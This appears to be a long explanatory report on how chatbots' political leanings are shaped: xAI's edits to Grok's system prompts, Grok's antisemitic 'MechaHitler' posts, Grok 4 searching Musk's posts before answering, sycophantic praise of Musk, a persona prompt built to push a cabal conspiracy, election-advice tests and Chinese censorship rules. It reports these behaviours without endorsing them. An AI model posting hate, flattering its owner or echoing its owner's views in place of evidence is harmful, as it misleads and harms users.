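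If the wording is roughly right, Grok followed only half of the instruction. Its reply about the baseball player changed the subject to South Africa, but it called the genocide claim "highly debated" and said that South African courts had described the narrative as "imagined". The instruction apparently affected Grok's choice of topic more than its conclusion. The full reply appears in Czopek (2025), *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an account of Grok's failures for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

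Musk, who grew up in South Africa, often shares claims about discrimination and violence against white people there, and the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. Many observers therefore suspected that Musk or someone close to him had made the change, but these facts do not show who did. That month, Grok also wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI attributed that answer to the unauthorised change as well, without explaining how an instruction about South Africa could have caused it.

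xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to hire staff to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could "give feedback to every prompt change", in the words of a statement that VentureBeat reprinted. These were sensible measures, but xAI had known since February that one employee could alter Grok's political answers alone. Even if both changes really were unauthorised, the company was responsible for the weak controls that allowed the second.

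### "Politically incorrect" by policy

The changes in the summer of 2025 were official. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unclear which of these, if any, xAI used.

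Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI updated Grok's published prompt, instructing it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, notes that an earlier version had already warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The new version went further by telling Grok to presume that media viewpoints were biased before reading them. One user soon received the answer that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", with a reference to the conservative Heritage Foundation.

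On 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic messages. In reply to a provocative post from an account using the name Cindy Steinberg, it linked Jewish surnames to left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", it named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". Users spread screenshots, and xAI temporarily took Grok offline, deleted posts and promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

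xAI gave its explanation on 12 July. An update on the night of 7 July had put outdated instructions back into the prompt, where they remained for 16 hours. This makes the update an accident by xAI's account, neither a policy nor the act of a rogue employee. To find the cause, the company ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and testing what changes. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted the three lines that it blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

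These lines could easily have worked together. An instruction to match the tone of the thread produces another joke under a joke about baseball, but more hate under a string of hateful posts. xAI found that Grok had put being engaging ahead of its other rules, and Musk similarly said that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". According to KnowTechie, the historian Angus Johnston disagreed, pointing to hateful posts that Grok had started without provocation. His examples count against the theory that Grok merely copied its users, but not against xAI's whole account, since the line about causing offence did not depend on what users wrote.

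The published instruction to be politically incorrect may also have contributed. xAI added it only days before the posts, removed it afterwards, and restored it on 15 July. Restoring it suggests that the company did not consider it the main cause. Outsiders could not repeat the ablations because they did not have the complete prompt.

xAI and Musk also seemed to disagree about where the fault lay. The company blamed the instructions and cleared the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports. On the same day, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative quotes his complaint that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both left-wing answers and MechaHitler. Both explanations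 may be partly right. The instructions set off the posts, but Grok could only write them because it had learned from text of that kind.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, a day after the Hitler posts. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. For example, when Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and allowed one word, its log showed a search of Musk's posts for "Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas". It made similar searches for questions on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not for one about the best type of mango.

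No known instruction told Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the official prompt called for sources "representing all parties" on contentious topics. Willison suggested that Grok had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so treated his views as a guide to its own. The effect of changing a question's wording supports this explanation. When a question about whom to support began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you", Grok gave a longer answer with a table of arguments for each side.

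xAI gave much the same explanation. In a statement that Fortune (2025) quotes, the company said that Grok had no opinion as an AI and therefore searched for what xAI or Musk had said, "to align itself with the company". The statement also described a stranger fault. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the reports about MechaHitler and gave that as its name. A failure caused by one prompt had become a source for the next model.

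xAI first added a note to Grok's prompt that relying on its developers' public remarks was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". By 15 July it had added a rule that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company also said that a fix to the model itself was coming. The case differs from the earlier ones because the owner's views could shape the answers without any instruction from him. Observers could easily mistake such behaviour for the result of a secret order, and they could not have predicted it from a complete copy of the prompt.

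### Testing the old prompts again

In September 2025, the New York Times published a test of the effects of these changes. Reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They tested it with different system prompts that xAI had published over the preceding months. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* describes the method and gives some of the answers.

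More than half of Grok's 41 answers had moved to the right, mostly on government or the economy, by the version of 11 July, which told it to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData quotes. That leaves at most about six unchanged. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the Hitler posts shifted the answers well to the left, but the company undid this within days.

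The table lists three of the larger reversals. The first comes from the test with reconstructed prompts. The last concerns a reply on X that Musk disliked and promised to "fix" by the next morning (WBUR, 2025).

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Could not say "without neutral statistics" (16 May) | "the left has been associated with more violent incidents" (6 July) |
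| How many genders are there? | "potentially infinite" (8 July) | Two; the earlier view was "subjective fluff" (11 July) |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | "misinformation and disinformation" | "low fertility rates" |

The reporters also tested the version that xAI sold to businesses, without the prompts used on X. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant resulted from deliberate editorial choices. This conclusion is reasonable, and the evidence for it is better than for most claims about chatbots' politics, because the reporters could change the prompt and keep the questions the same.

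An answer that resembles ChatGPT's is not necessarily in the centre, since many tests place ChatGPT on the left. The business version may also have had its own instructions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists, among the texts xAI has published, short prompts that the company inserts before requests to its API. The reporters could reconstruct only what xAI had made public, which did not include the lines the company blamed for the Hitler posts.

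### Why one sentence reaches so far

Before a model writes each word, it processes all the text so far, which always includes the system prompt. An instruction about the media is therefore present even when someone asks about baseball. The model has learned from training how such an instruction usually affects the text that follows, but it has no separate list of topics to which the instruction applies.

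"Politically incorrect" also tells a model more than its literal meaning. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has learned two ways of writing about politics, an ordinary one with a 95% share and a provocative one with 5%. Suppose also that the phrase is 20 times as common around the provocative kind. Once the phrase is in the prompt, the share of provocative writing rises to

(0.05 × 20) ÷ (0.05 × 20 + 0.95) = 1 ÷ 1.95 ≈ 0.51, or about 51%.

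The provocative writers in the training text also had opinions about vaccines, immigrants and Jews, so the phrase makes those opinions more likely too, although it mentions none of these subjects. Something similar seems to have happened when Graham and colleagues put five slanted economics answers into GPT-4.1's instructions, although real models do not store two labelled styles. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond".

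The same arithmetic shows why a prompt can also fail. If training has reduced the provocative answer to a particular question to 0.1%, the phrase raises it only to

(0.001 × 20) ÷ (0.001 × 20 + 0.999) ≈ 0.02, or about 2%.

Post-training may explain why Grok's answers on abortion and discrimination resisted the new prompts. It usually includes many examples about tolerance and stereotypes, as the data for OLMo 3 did, and these may leave a model with firmer habits on those subjects than on taxes or regulation.

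This would explain why some answers did not move, but not why a third of the answers moved left. Perhaps the instruction to think independently led Grok towards its trained tendencies on those subjects. The prompts also changed in several ways at once, and some answers may have varied by chance. The test does not distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that xAI could not move all of Grok's political answers together, even with repeated attempts.

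### Instructions compared with retraining

Changing a system prompt takes little effort. xAI revised Grok's instructions at least five times between 6 and 15 July, and it could withdraw a bad one within hours. According to Platformer, two computer scientists discussing the May incident told the news site 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a chatbot's output extremely fast, with no regard for the effect on everything else, would edit the system prompt.

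Developers have more controlled methods than written instructions. In 2024, Anthropic released a demonstration called Golden Gate Claude. Researchers had located the parts of the model that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them, which took far more work than writing a sentence of instructions. The chatbot then brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything, much as Grok brought up South Africa, though Anthropic intended this effect.

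Retraining takes longer still, but it can change tendencies that a prompt leaves in place. After the Hitler posts, Musk put his hopes in the next foundation model and said xAI was being more selective about its training data. xAI had also been using post-training to shape Grok's politics. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* cites internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, that contained instructions for the people who label training examples. These workers were to mark examples expressing "woke ideology" and to avoid "social phobias", a term that covered racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia.

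The most important difference may be that political preferences are harder to detect in training than in a prompt. Users who read the February prompt could quote the sentence they objected to and ask xAI to remove it. After retraining, they have no such sentence to quote, and any change in the model's answers could come from new data, new raters or ordinary improvements. The public learned of the labelling rules only because someone gave the documents to a reporter. An owner who wanted to avoid another scandal would therefore have good reason to move political preferences from the prompt into the model.

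Grok's lean may have moved in this way. In 2025, Grok without xAI's public prompts answered the NORC questions much as its rivals did. In the 2026 election test described at the start, Grok nearly always chose the Republican, even through the API. These results only suggest a shift, because the election test forced a choice between two candidates and the NORC questions did not, and xAI can still insert instructions before API requests.

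### Praise for Musk and a "based" Grok

In November 2025, around the release of Grok 4.1, users discovered that Grok praised Musk extravagantly when they asked it to describe him or compare him with other famous people. It ranked him as "the world's top human". Four months earlier, xAI had told Grok 4 not to take its opinions from him. Users could not tell from the answers alone whether the praise came from a new instruction, training or leading questions. Early reviewers also found Grok 4.1 more sycophantic toward users than previous versions, which would have made leading questions more effective.

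By 2026, xAI was openly advertising Grok's politics. When the company began to release Grok 4.20, Musk wrote that the model was "BASED", a slang term of approval for someone who ignores liberal opinion. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) quotes an xAI spokesperson who called the model "the only non-woke AI in existence" and promised "unfiltered, evidence-based answers". As proof, Musk shared screenshots of short answers to loaded questions. Grok answered no when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude answered yes and Gemini called the matter complex. Grok also answered no when asked for a yes or no on whether Donald Trump is racist, while the others declined to choose.

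Other users added a question about whether Trump had been right to authorise an attack on Iran, and Grok answered yes while ChatGPT answered no. Musk praised Grok because it "doesn't equivocate", but a confident answer can be wrong. Such screenshots are good evidence that Grok differs from its rivals but poor evidence that it is more truthful, because each question depends partly on values or definitions and a one-word answer leaves out the facts a reader would need to judge it.

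### Correcting a lean or creating one

xAI's defence is that other developers have released left-leaning models and that it is trying to correct the same fault in its own. The first part is largely true. Grok did test left of centre in 2023, its rivals mostly still do, and the training text that researchers have examined leans the same way. The evidence also does not show that Grok always ended up on the right. In the Washington Post's 2026 test, it still gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average, as Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports. Stray and colleagues also found that liberals and conservatives approved of Grok 4.1's answers about equally.

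xAI seems to have adjusted Grok in response to its owner's complaints rather than against a stated baseline. By early 2025, Grok was already doing well on some measures of balance. Miller mentions a report by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that ranked it a close second to Gemini, apparently as one of the least biased models. According to Platformer, Musk had shared research that put Grok closer to the centre than its rivals. xAI still pushed Grok further right that summer, after Musk publicly objected to particular answers. A company correcting a measured lean would have tested the model before and after each change and published the results.

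The claim to seek truth is harder to defend. A rule to ignore sources that accuse two named men cannot make an answer more accurate, whatever one thinks of the sources. xAI disowned that rule, but its official policy had a similar weakness. Under that policy, Grok was to assume that opinions from the media were biased, yet it still drew on posts from X, where Mahadevan says misinformation can be rampant. The requirement that politically incorrect claims be well substantiated was a safeguard in principle. It did not prevent the posts of 8 July, though xAI says other instructions overrode Grok's rules that day.

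Grok's June answer on violence, which angered Musk, was about how deadly attacks were, while its July answer was about how many incidents there had been. The two answers could both be true, so the second did not refute the first but used a comparison that favoured the other side. The question about the greatest threat to civilisation has no factual answer, and Grok replaced one opinion with another that Musk holds.

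Climate change allows a clearer test, because scientists largely agree on the basic facts. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that observers saw Grok promote fringe views it had not promoted before. If the aim was to make Grok more accurate, this change did the opposite. It also shows a general problem with telling a model to distrust mainstream sources, since those sources are often right and the model cannot measure global temperatures itself.

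Grok's competitors are not reliably accurate either. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. That figure combines all four chatbots, so it is not evidence that Grok is less accurate than the others or, as xAI claims, that Grok alone tells the truth.

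### What xAI publishes, and what it leaves out

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight AI companies and found that only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their main chatbots. xAI published the prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3, the bot that replies on X and the feature that explains posts, as well as the text inserted before API requests. OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers published nothing comparable. On this measure xAI was more open than most of the industry, and many of the facts in this case are known only because it published these prompts.

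However, the collection was never a complete record. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the collection's history for the line about offending people who are politically correct and did not find it, so xAI had run its most damaging instruction in public without ever publishing it. He also noted that employees updated the collection by hand, and recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use. Gruber (2025) wrote that publishing the prompts had been xAI's main argument for trust after the South Africa incident, but the company had not published all of them.

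Willison originally complained that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, seemed to hide its prompt. He later added that this might have been a display error, and that a prompt users had extracted from it might have come from a web search. As his corrections show, a prompt that people obtain by questioning the chatbot may not be the real one. In another case, xAI's own website accidentally exposed the instructions for several of Grok's characters. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that one of them was supposed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. Users choose such a character, so this differs from slanting the ordinary Grok, but it shows how many of Grok's instructions can be outside the main prompt.

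The published prompts also seem to be out of date. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub, listed the last change to the collection as six months old. xAI had released Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 in the meantime. The old instructions may still have applied to both, but given how often the company revised them in 2025, it had more probably stopped publishing the changes. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI laboratory that still published the prompts of its consumer chatbots. In July, xAI released the code of its programming assistant, Grok Build, and Willison found the main system prompt in it, but that product has little to do with politics.

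Even a complete and current collection of prompts would show only what companies wanted their chatbots to do, and outsiders would still have to question the chatbots to find out how they respond. Anyone could read in early July 2025 that xAI had told Grok to be politically incorrect, but xAI's own engineers had to run experiments to discover which of Grok's instructions had led it to praise Hitler.

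## Grok's sources: Grokipedia, web search and advice on how to vote

An owner can also change a chatbot's politics by changing its source material, without giving it political instructions. In June 2025, about two weeks before the Hitler posts, Musk announced on X that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors. The company would then retrain Grok on the result.

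Such a rewrite could remove the imbalance that Ceron and colleagues found in training text. In their sample of Dolma 3, turning 44% of the left-leaning documents into neutral ones would make the two sides equal, and a model trained on the new version would probably lean less to the left. But Grok would decide what counts as an error based on what it had learned from similar texts, so mistakes that most of its sources share would probably survive. Any instruction to distrust the media could also affect every page it rewrote.

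### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, is the closest thing to this rewrite that xAI has published. At a podcast conference in September 2025, Musk described how Grok drew on Wikipedia and other sources. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, complained that Wikipedia was biased and suggested publishing Grok's version as Grokipedia. Musk delayed the launch to "purge out the propaganda" and opened the site on 27 October 2025 with over 800,000 articles, compared with more than seven million on English Wikipedia.

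Musk said that his team had told Grok to compile Wikipedia's top million articles and change their content. Some articles stayed nearly identical to the originals, including those on the chipmaker AMD and the PlayStation 5, while Grok wrote others from scratch. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides which to accept. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that from December 2025 Grok was also suggesting more changes than people, and that it soon made over three-quarters of all suggestions. The updates stopped in spring 2026 and resumed in September.

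One analysis of heavily edited Wikipedia articles found that their Grokipedia counterparts were much longer but had fewer references for their length. A Cornell University preprint found that Grokipedia cited sites that earlier research had rated as having very low credibility, including 42 citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. This suggests that xAI did not exclude even the most obvious extremist sites. Such citations were a small share of the total, though, so they are not evidence that typical articles rely on these sites.

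Journalists found a clearer slant in particular articles. The Guardian described pages that supported eugenics with supposed "empirical evidence" and dismissed criticism of it as suppression by left-wing sources. According to The Atlantic, Grokipedia presented "white genocide" as happening now, whereas Grok had called the claim "highly debated" in May 2025. The journalists chose contentious subjects, so their examples do not show how common the slant is, but its direction matches Musk's announced aim of removing the "woke" from Wikipedia.

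Many of Grokipedia's errors have nothing to do with politics. PolitiFact found that its article on the Canadian singer Feist copied Wikipedia's but added that her father had died in May 2021, citing an article from 2017. Estimating Grokipedia's political slant would require a random sample of articles and a way to separate slanted changes from ordinary errors like this one.

xAI does not publish its training corpora, so outsiders cannot tell whether it carried out the second half of Musk's plan and trained a later Grok on the rewritten text.

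### Other chatbots as readers

Grokipedia can influence chatbots that Musk does not own, because many of them search the open web. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 frequently cited Grokipedia. The same month, The Verge found that Google's Gemini and AI search features, Microsoft's Copilot, and Perplexity used it for obscure or highly specific questions. Such questions have few reliable sources online, and these data voids also helped pro-Russian sites.

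This influence depends on search engines. SEO Engico reported that Grokipedia's clicks from Google Search rose from 19 in November 2025 to about 3.2 million a month by January, but that its rankings fell sharply in February, including in Google's AI answers. Google could therefore reduce Grokipedia's reach in a few weeks, without retraining any model. The reports count citations, but a chatbot can cite a slanted page without adopting its view.

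A site can become a common source for chatbots even if its owner is not famous. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, describe one such site, the Ballot Brief. Its developer, Ben Torres Ezrick, used AI agents to collect information on thousands of candidates and hoped that chatbots would use it. In the Washington Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Ezrick seems to have wanted to inform voters, but a campaign could build a similar site to persuade them.

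### Asking two models for a vote

Convovo's test before the 2026 US midterms gives some evidence of how search affects political advice. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) describes the design. On 21 October, the researchers asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. They asked about each race three times, for 1,437 answers per model. The question gave only the name of the race, so each model had to find the candidates with its own company's search tool.

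The widely reported figures of 92% for Grok and 97% for GPT cover only the answers that named a Republican or a Democrat. Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 such answers, and GPT the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111. Counting every answer gives lower shares:

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| Republican | 952 (66%) | 29 (2%) |
| Democrat | 86 (6%) | 1,082 (75%) |
| Refusal | 375 (26%) | 313 (22%) |
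| Other candidate | 24 (2%) | 13 (1%) |

The higher percentages better measure which way a model leans once it agrees to choose. The lower ones show how often someone asking this question through the API would have received a recommendation for that party. The models differ greatly on both measures, and no plausible pattern among the refusals could reverse the result.

Grok and GPT also used different sources. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok cited X in 41% of its answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also used non-partisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026), some of the outlets GPT relied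 on have content partnerships with OpenAI, so a business agreement may affect which news a model uses even if neither side had a political aim.

Each model wrote its own search queries, so their research differed before they opened any page. Grok searched more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT searched more often for their positions on health care and abortion. GPT sometimes looked up the Democrat and neglected the Republican opponent. Grok more often compared the two, and was more likely to choose the Democrat when the Republican was involved in a major controversy. Grok's choices therefore seem to have depended partly on its search results, which its queries influenced.

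### The test without search

Convovo then turned search off and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. In a trial with 30 races, GPT chose the Democrat 24 times and the Republican once, and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three. In the full set of 479 races, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 races (92%), and GPT did so in 43 (9%).

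Tapan Parikh, who led the study, concluded that GPT's decision comes largely from its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, whereas Grok's depends mainly on its search terms and sources. The evidence for GPT is good, since it still favoured Democrats when it could not search. The conclusion about Grok is less secure because the follow-up test differed from the main one in two ways: it gave the models the names and did not let them search.

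Grok might have refused because it had no sources to support a recommendation. But a list of candidates with party labels may also have made the question look more like a request to take sides, which Grok could have been trained to decline. A refusal also doesn't show what preference the model has, and three choices are too few to reveal one. Convovo also asked the original question with only search removed, but a model may then be unable to answer because it does not know who is standing. A version with both search and names would allow a direct comparison with the follow-up.

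Grok's API requests contained about 1,240 more input tokens than the researchers had written. They had added no system prompt and could neither read nor remove the extra text. Parikh thinks it may contain hidden instructions. At the usual rate of about three-quarters of an English word per token, it would be about 900 words long. That is more than enough for a political instruction, since one sentence noticeably affected Grok in 2025, but it would also be a reasonable length for a description of the search tool, with rules on when to use it and how to cite pages. Antipov (2026) notes in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* that neither the origin of the text nor its effect on the answers is known. With this text included, the test measured Grok as xAI delivers it to developers, not the model alone.

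### What voters saw

The consumer apps at first refused Convovo's question, and tests with ordinary users suggest that ChatGPT usually avoids direct recommendations. CITP's audit of users' own accounts found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But on the day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

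The audit also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations had a small effect on the political slant of its answers. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale. The sources and tone hardly changed, so the difference seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

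### The Communist Party in Japan

Web search seemed to produce a very different lean in Japan's election of February 2026. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked chatbot models which of 11 parties an invented voter should support. They created 100 profiles for each of Japan's 11 electoral regions by combining two genders, an urban or rural home and 25 policy conditions. The policy conditions were a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion on each of 12 issues, plus a control with no opinion.

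They gave the resulting 1,100 profiles, in Japanese, to GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, with web search on, on each of the last seven days of the campaign. One version of Grok searched only the web and the other also searched X. They also gave the profiles to an older model, GPT-4o Mini, on five of those days, making 36,300 requests in all.

When the prompt stated no opinion, the models chose the Communist Party in 0% to 7.3% of their answers, while GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok named the governing Liberal Democratic Party in 41% to 50%. Most left-leaning opinions raised the Communist Party's share sharply. The table gives the change in percentage points for four of them.

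| Voter's opinion | Grok, web only | Grok, web and X | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ban corporate donations | +97.7 | +99.7 | +84.7 | +88.3 | +33.8 |
| Keep the constitution unchanged | +97.4 | +98.4 | +65.8 | +37.3 | +54.4 |
| Cooperate with China | −0.3 | +1.0 | +60.4 | +41.7 | +0.5 |
| End the sales tax on food | −1.6 | 0.0 | −7.3 | +5.8 | +5.1 |

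A voter's gender, by contrast, changed the Liberal Democrats' share by at most 7 points. The move to the Communists hardly occurred for the opinions on the food tax or foreign workers. Where it did occur, the party's platform does not fully explain it. On every issue where the Communists take a left-leaning position, at least one other party, usually the Social Democrats, takes the same one. On China, the Communists had said in a newspaper survey that they favoured neither closer ties nor a firmer line, yet GPT-5 Mini often recommended them to voters who wanted cooperation.

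Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models could read. The Communist Party publishes its newspaper, Akahata, on an open website, while major Japanese news outlets block AI programs from theirs. Akahata looks much like an ordinary news site, and some models classified it as one. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), gives the same explanation. It suggests that news publishers should negotiate access with AI companies and that election commissions should publish the parties' positions in a form that chatbots can read.

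The citations fit this explanation for GPT-5 Mini. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the largest type of source in 42.2% of its answers. The explanation fits Grok much less well. Grok's web-only version relied mostly on national newspapers in 48.0% of its answers and cited the business daily Nikkei about twice as often as the Communist Party's site, but it was among the models that moved most strongly to the Communists. Grok may not have been able to read the whole of every article it linked to, but it evidently had some access to the newspapers.

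A repeat of the experiment after the election weakens the explanation further. With search off, the effect of left-leaning opinions became much smaller in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed the same or grew slightly in GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Miyazaki and Hall also tested larger models with 100 profiles each. Left-leaning opinions raised the Communists' share by 56 points with search and 60 without it in GPT-5.4, by 43 and 42 points in Claude Opus 4.6, and by 46 and 40 points in Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every request without search, so it can't be compared.

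Open web pages may still be the cause in these models, but through training, since programs that collect training text could access Akahata as easily as search tools could. The models may also have learned to associate the defence of Japan's constitution with the Communist Party, which has campaigned on it for decades, and then followed the strongest association every time. That would be the same winner-take-all pattern as in the stories about Indian weddings. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

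### Steering or accident

The Japanese result is almost certainly an accident. Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all moved towards the Japanese Communist Party, which four rival companies have no obvious reason to promote. Grok moved as far as any of them, although its owner, Elon Musk, has given hundreds of millions of dollars to support Republicans. When Grok could also search X, which Musk controls, its recommendations shifted slightly to the left overall. The radical left party Reiwa gained the most, at 1.9 points.

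Available sources alone cannot explain the American result, because two models that could both search the web reached opposite conclusions. The difference must come largely from things the companies control, such as training, search tools and added instructions, but one or both companies may not have intended it. GPT's preference for Democrats is consistent with the left lean of ordinary training text, and OpenAI may have failed to remove that preference rather than chosen it. Deliberate steering is more plausible for Grok, because xAI has adjusted Grok's answers before and has advertised it as "non-woke". Convovo's test does not prove deliberate steering, since the preference for Republicans could have come from training, the search tool or the 1,240 tokens that nobody outside the company has read.

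Grokipedia is the clearest case of steering, because Musk announced its political purpose and his company controls the model that writes it. But nobody has yet measured whether it changes the political answers of the chatbots that cite it. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same questions twice, once with Grokipedia's article and once with Wikipedia's. Controlling the sources would also help with the election test. If Grok and GPT received identical pages about each race and could not search for more, any remaining difference in their answers could not come from their sources.

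## Chinese rules on what chatbots may say

The Chinese state sets political limits on what chatbots may say, and the companies that run them must enforce those limits or face penalties. China governs social media in the same way. Companies remove posts, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can fine or shut down companies that leave too much up. These rules apply to every company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, whereas Musk could steer only his own.

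### Registration before release

The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes their main political provisions. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 requires providers of any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file the service's algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. Violations carry penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

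The number of registered generative AI services more than doubled in a year, from 611 to 1,245 by the end of October 2026. The earlier figure comes from *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, by the Central European think tank CEIAS, and the later one from a November 2026 notice by the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps that only call a registered model through its API follow a simpler procedure with local offices, and their number rose from 306 to 955. Every app must display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

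The CAC also acts after a chatbot is released. During a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that two other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### The security standard

A phrase such as "core socialist values" is too vague to test, so a national standard turns it into procedures and numbers. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard.

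The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and most of the rest concern matters such as copyright, privacy and defamation. The table gives the main thresholds.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Data sources | Exclude any source if more than 5% of its sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
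| Training data | At least 96% of 4,000 items pass a check by people, and 98% of a larger sample pass an automatic check |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 terms, updated weekly |
| Generated answers | At least 90% of answers to 1,000 test questions contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | The model refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 |
| Questions to answer | The model refuses at most 5% of a sample of 300 |

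The last requirement prevents a company from blocking all questions about Chinese politics. The questions a model has to answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that refused all of these would fail, so the company has to train it to give acceptable answers. The standard does not supply the questions, so companies have to work out for themselves which questions about the political system are acceptable and which are forbidden.

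The 90% test applies to text "directly output by the model", before any further processing. A company therefore can't pass by putting a strict filter in front of an unrestricted model.

This standard is legally weaker than the Measures. A compliance guide by Tech Jack Solutions classes it as recommended, unlike the standard for labelling AI-generated content, which is mandatory. But the recommended standard's introduction says that it supports registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble registering. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unsure how far companies comply while they rush to develop new models.

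### Data, training and filters

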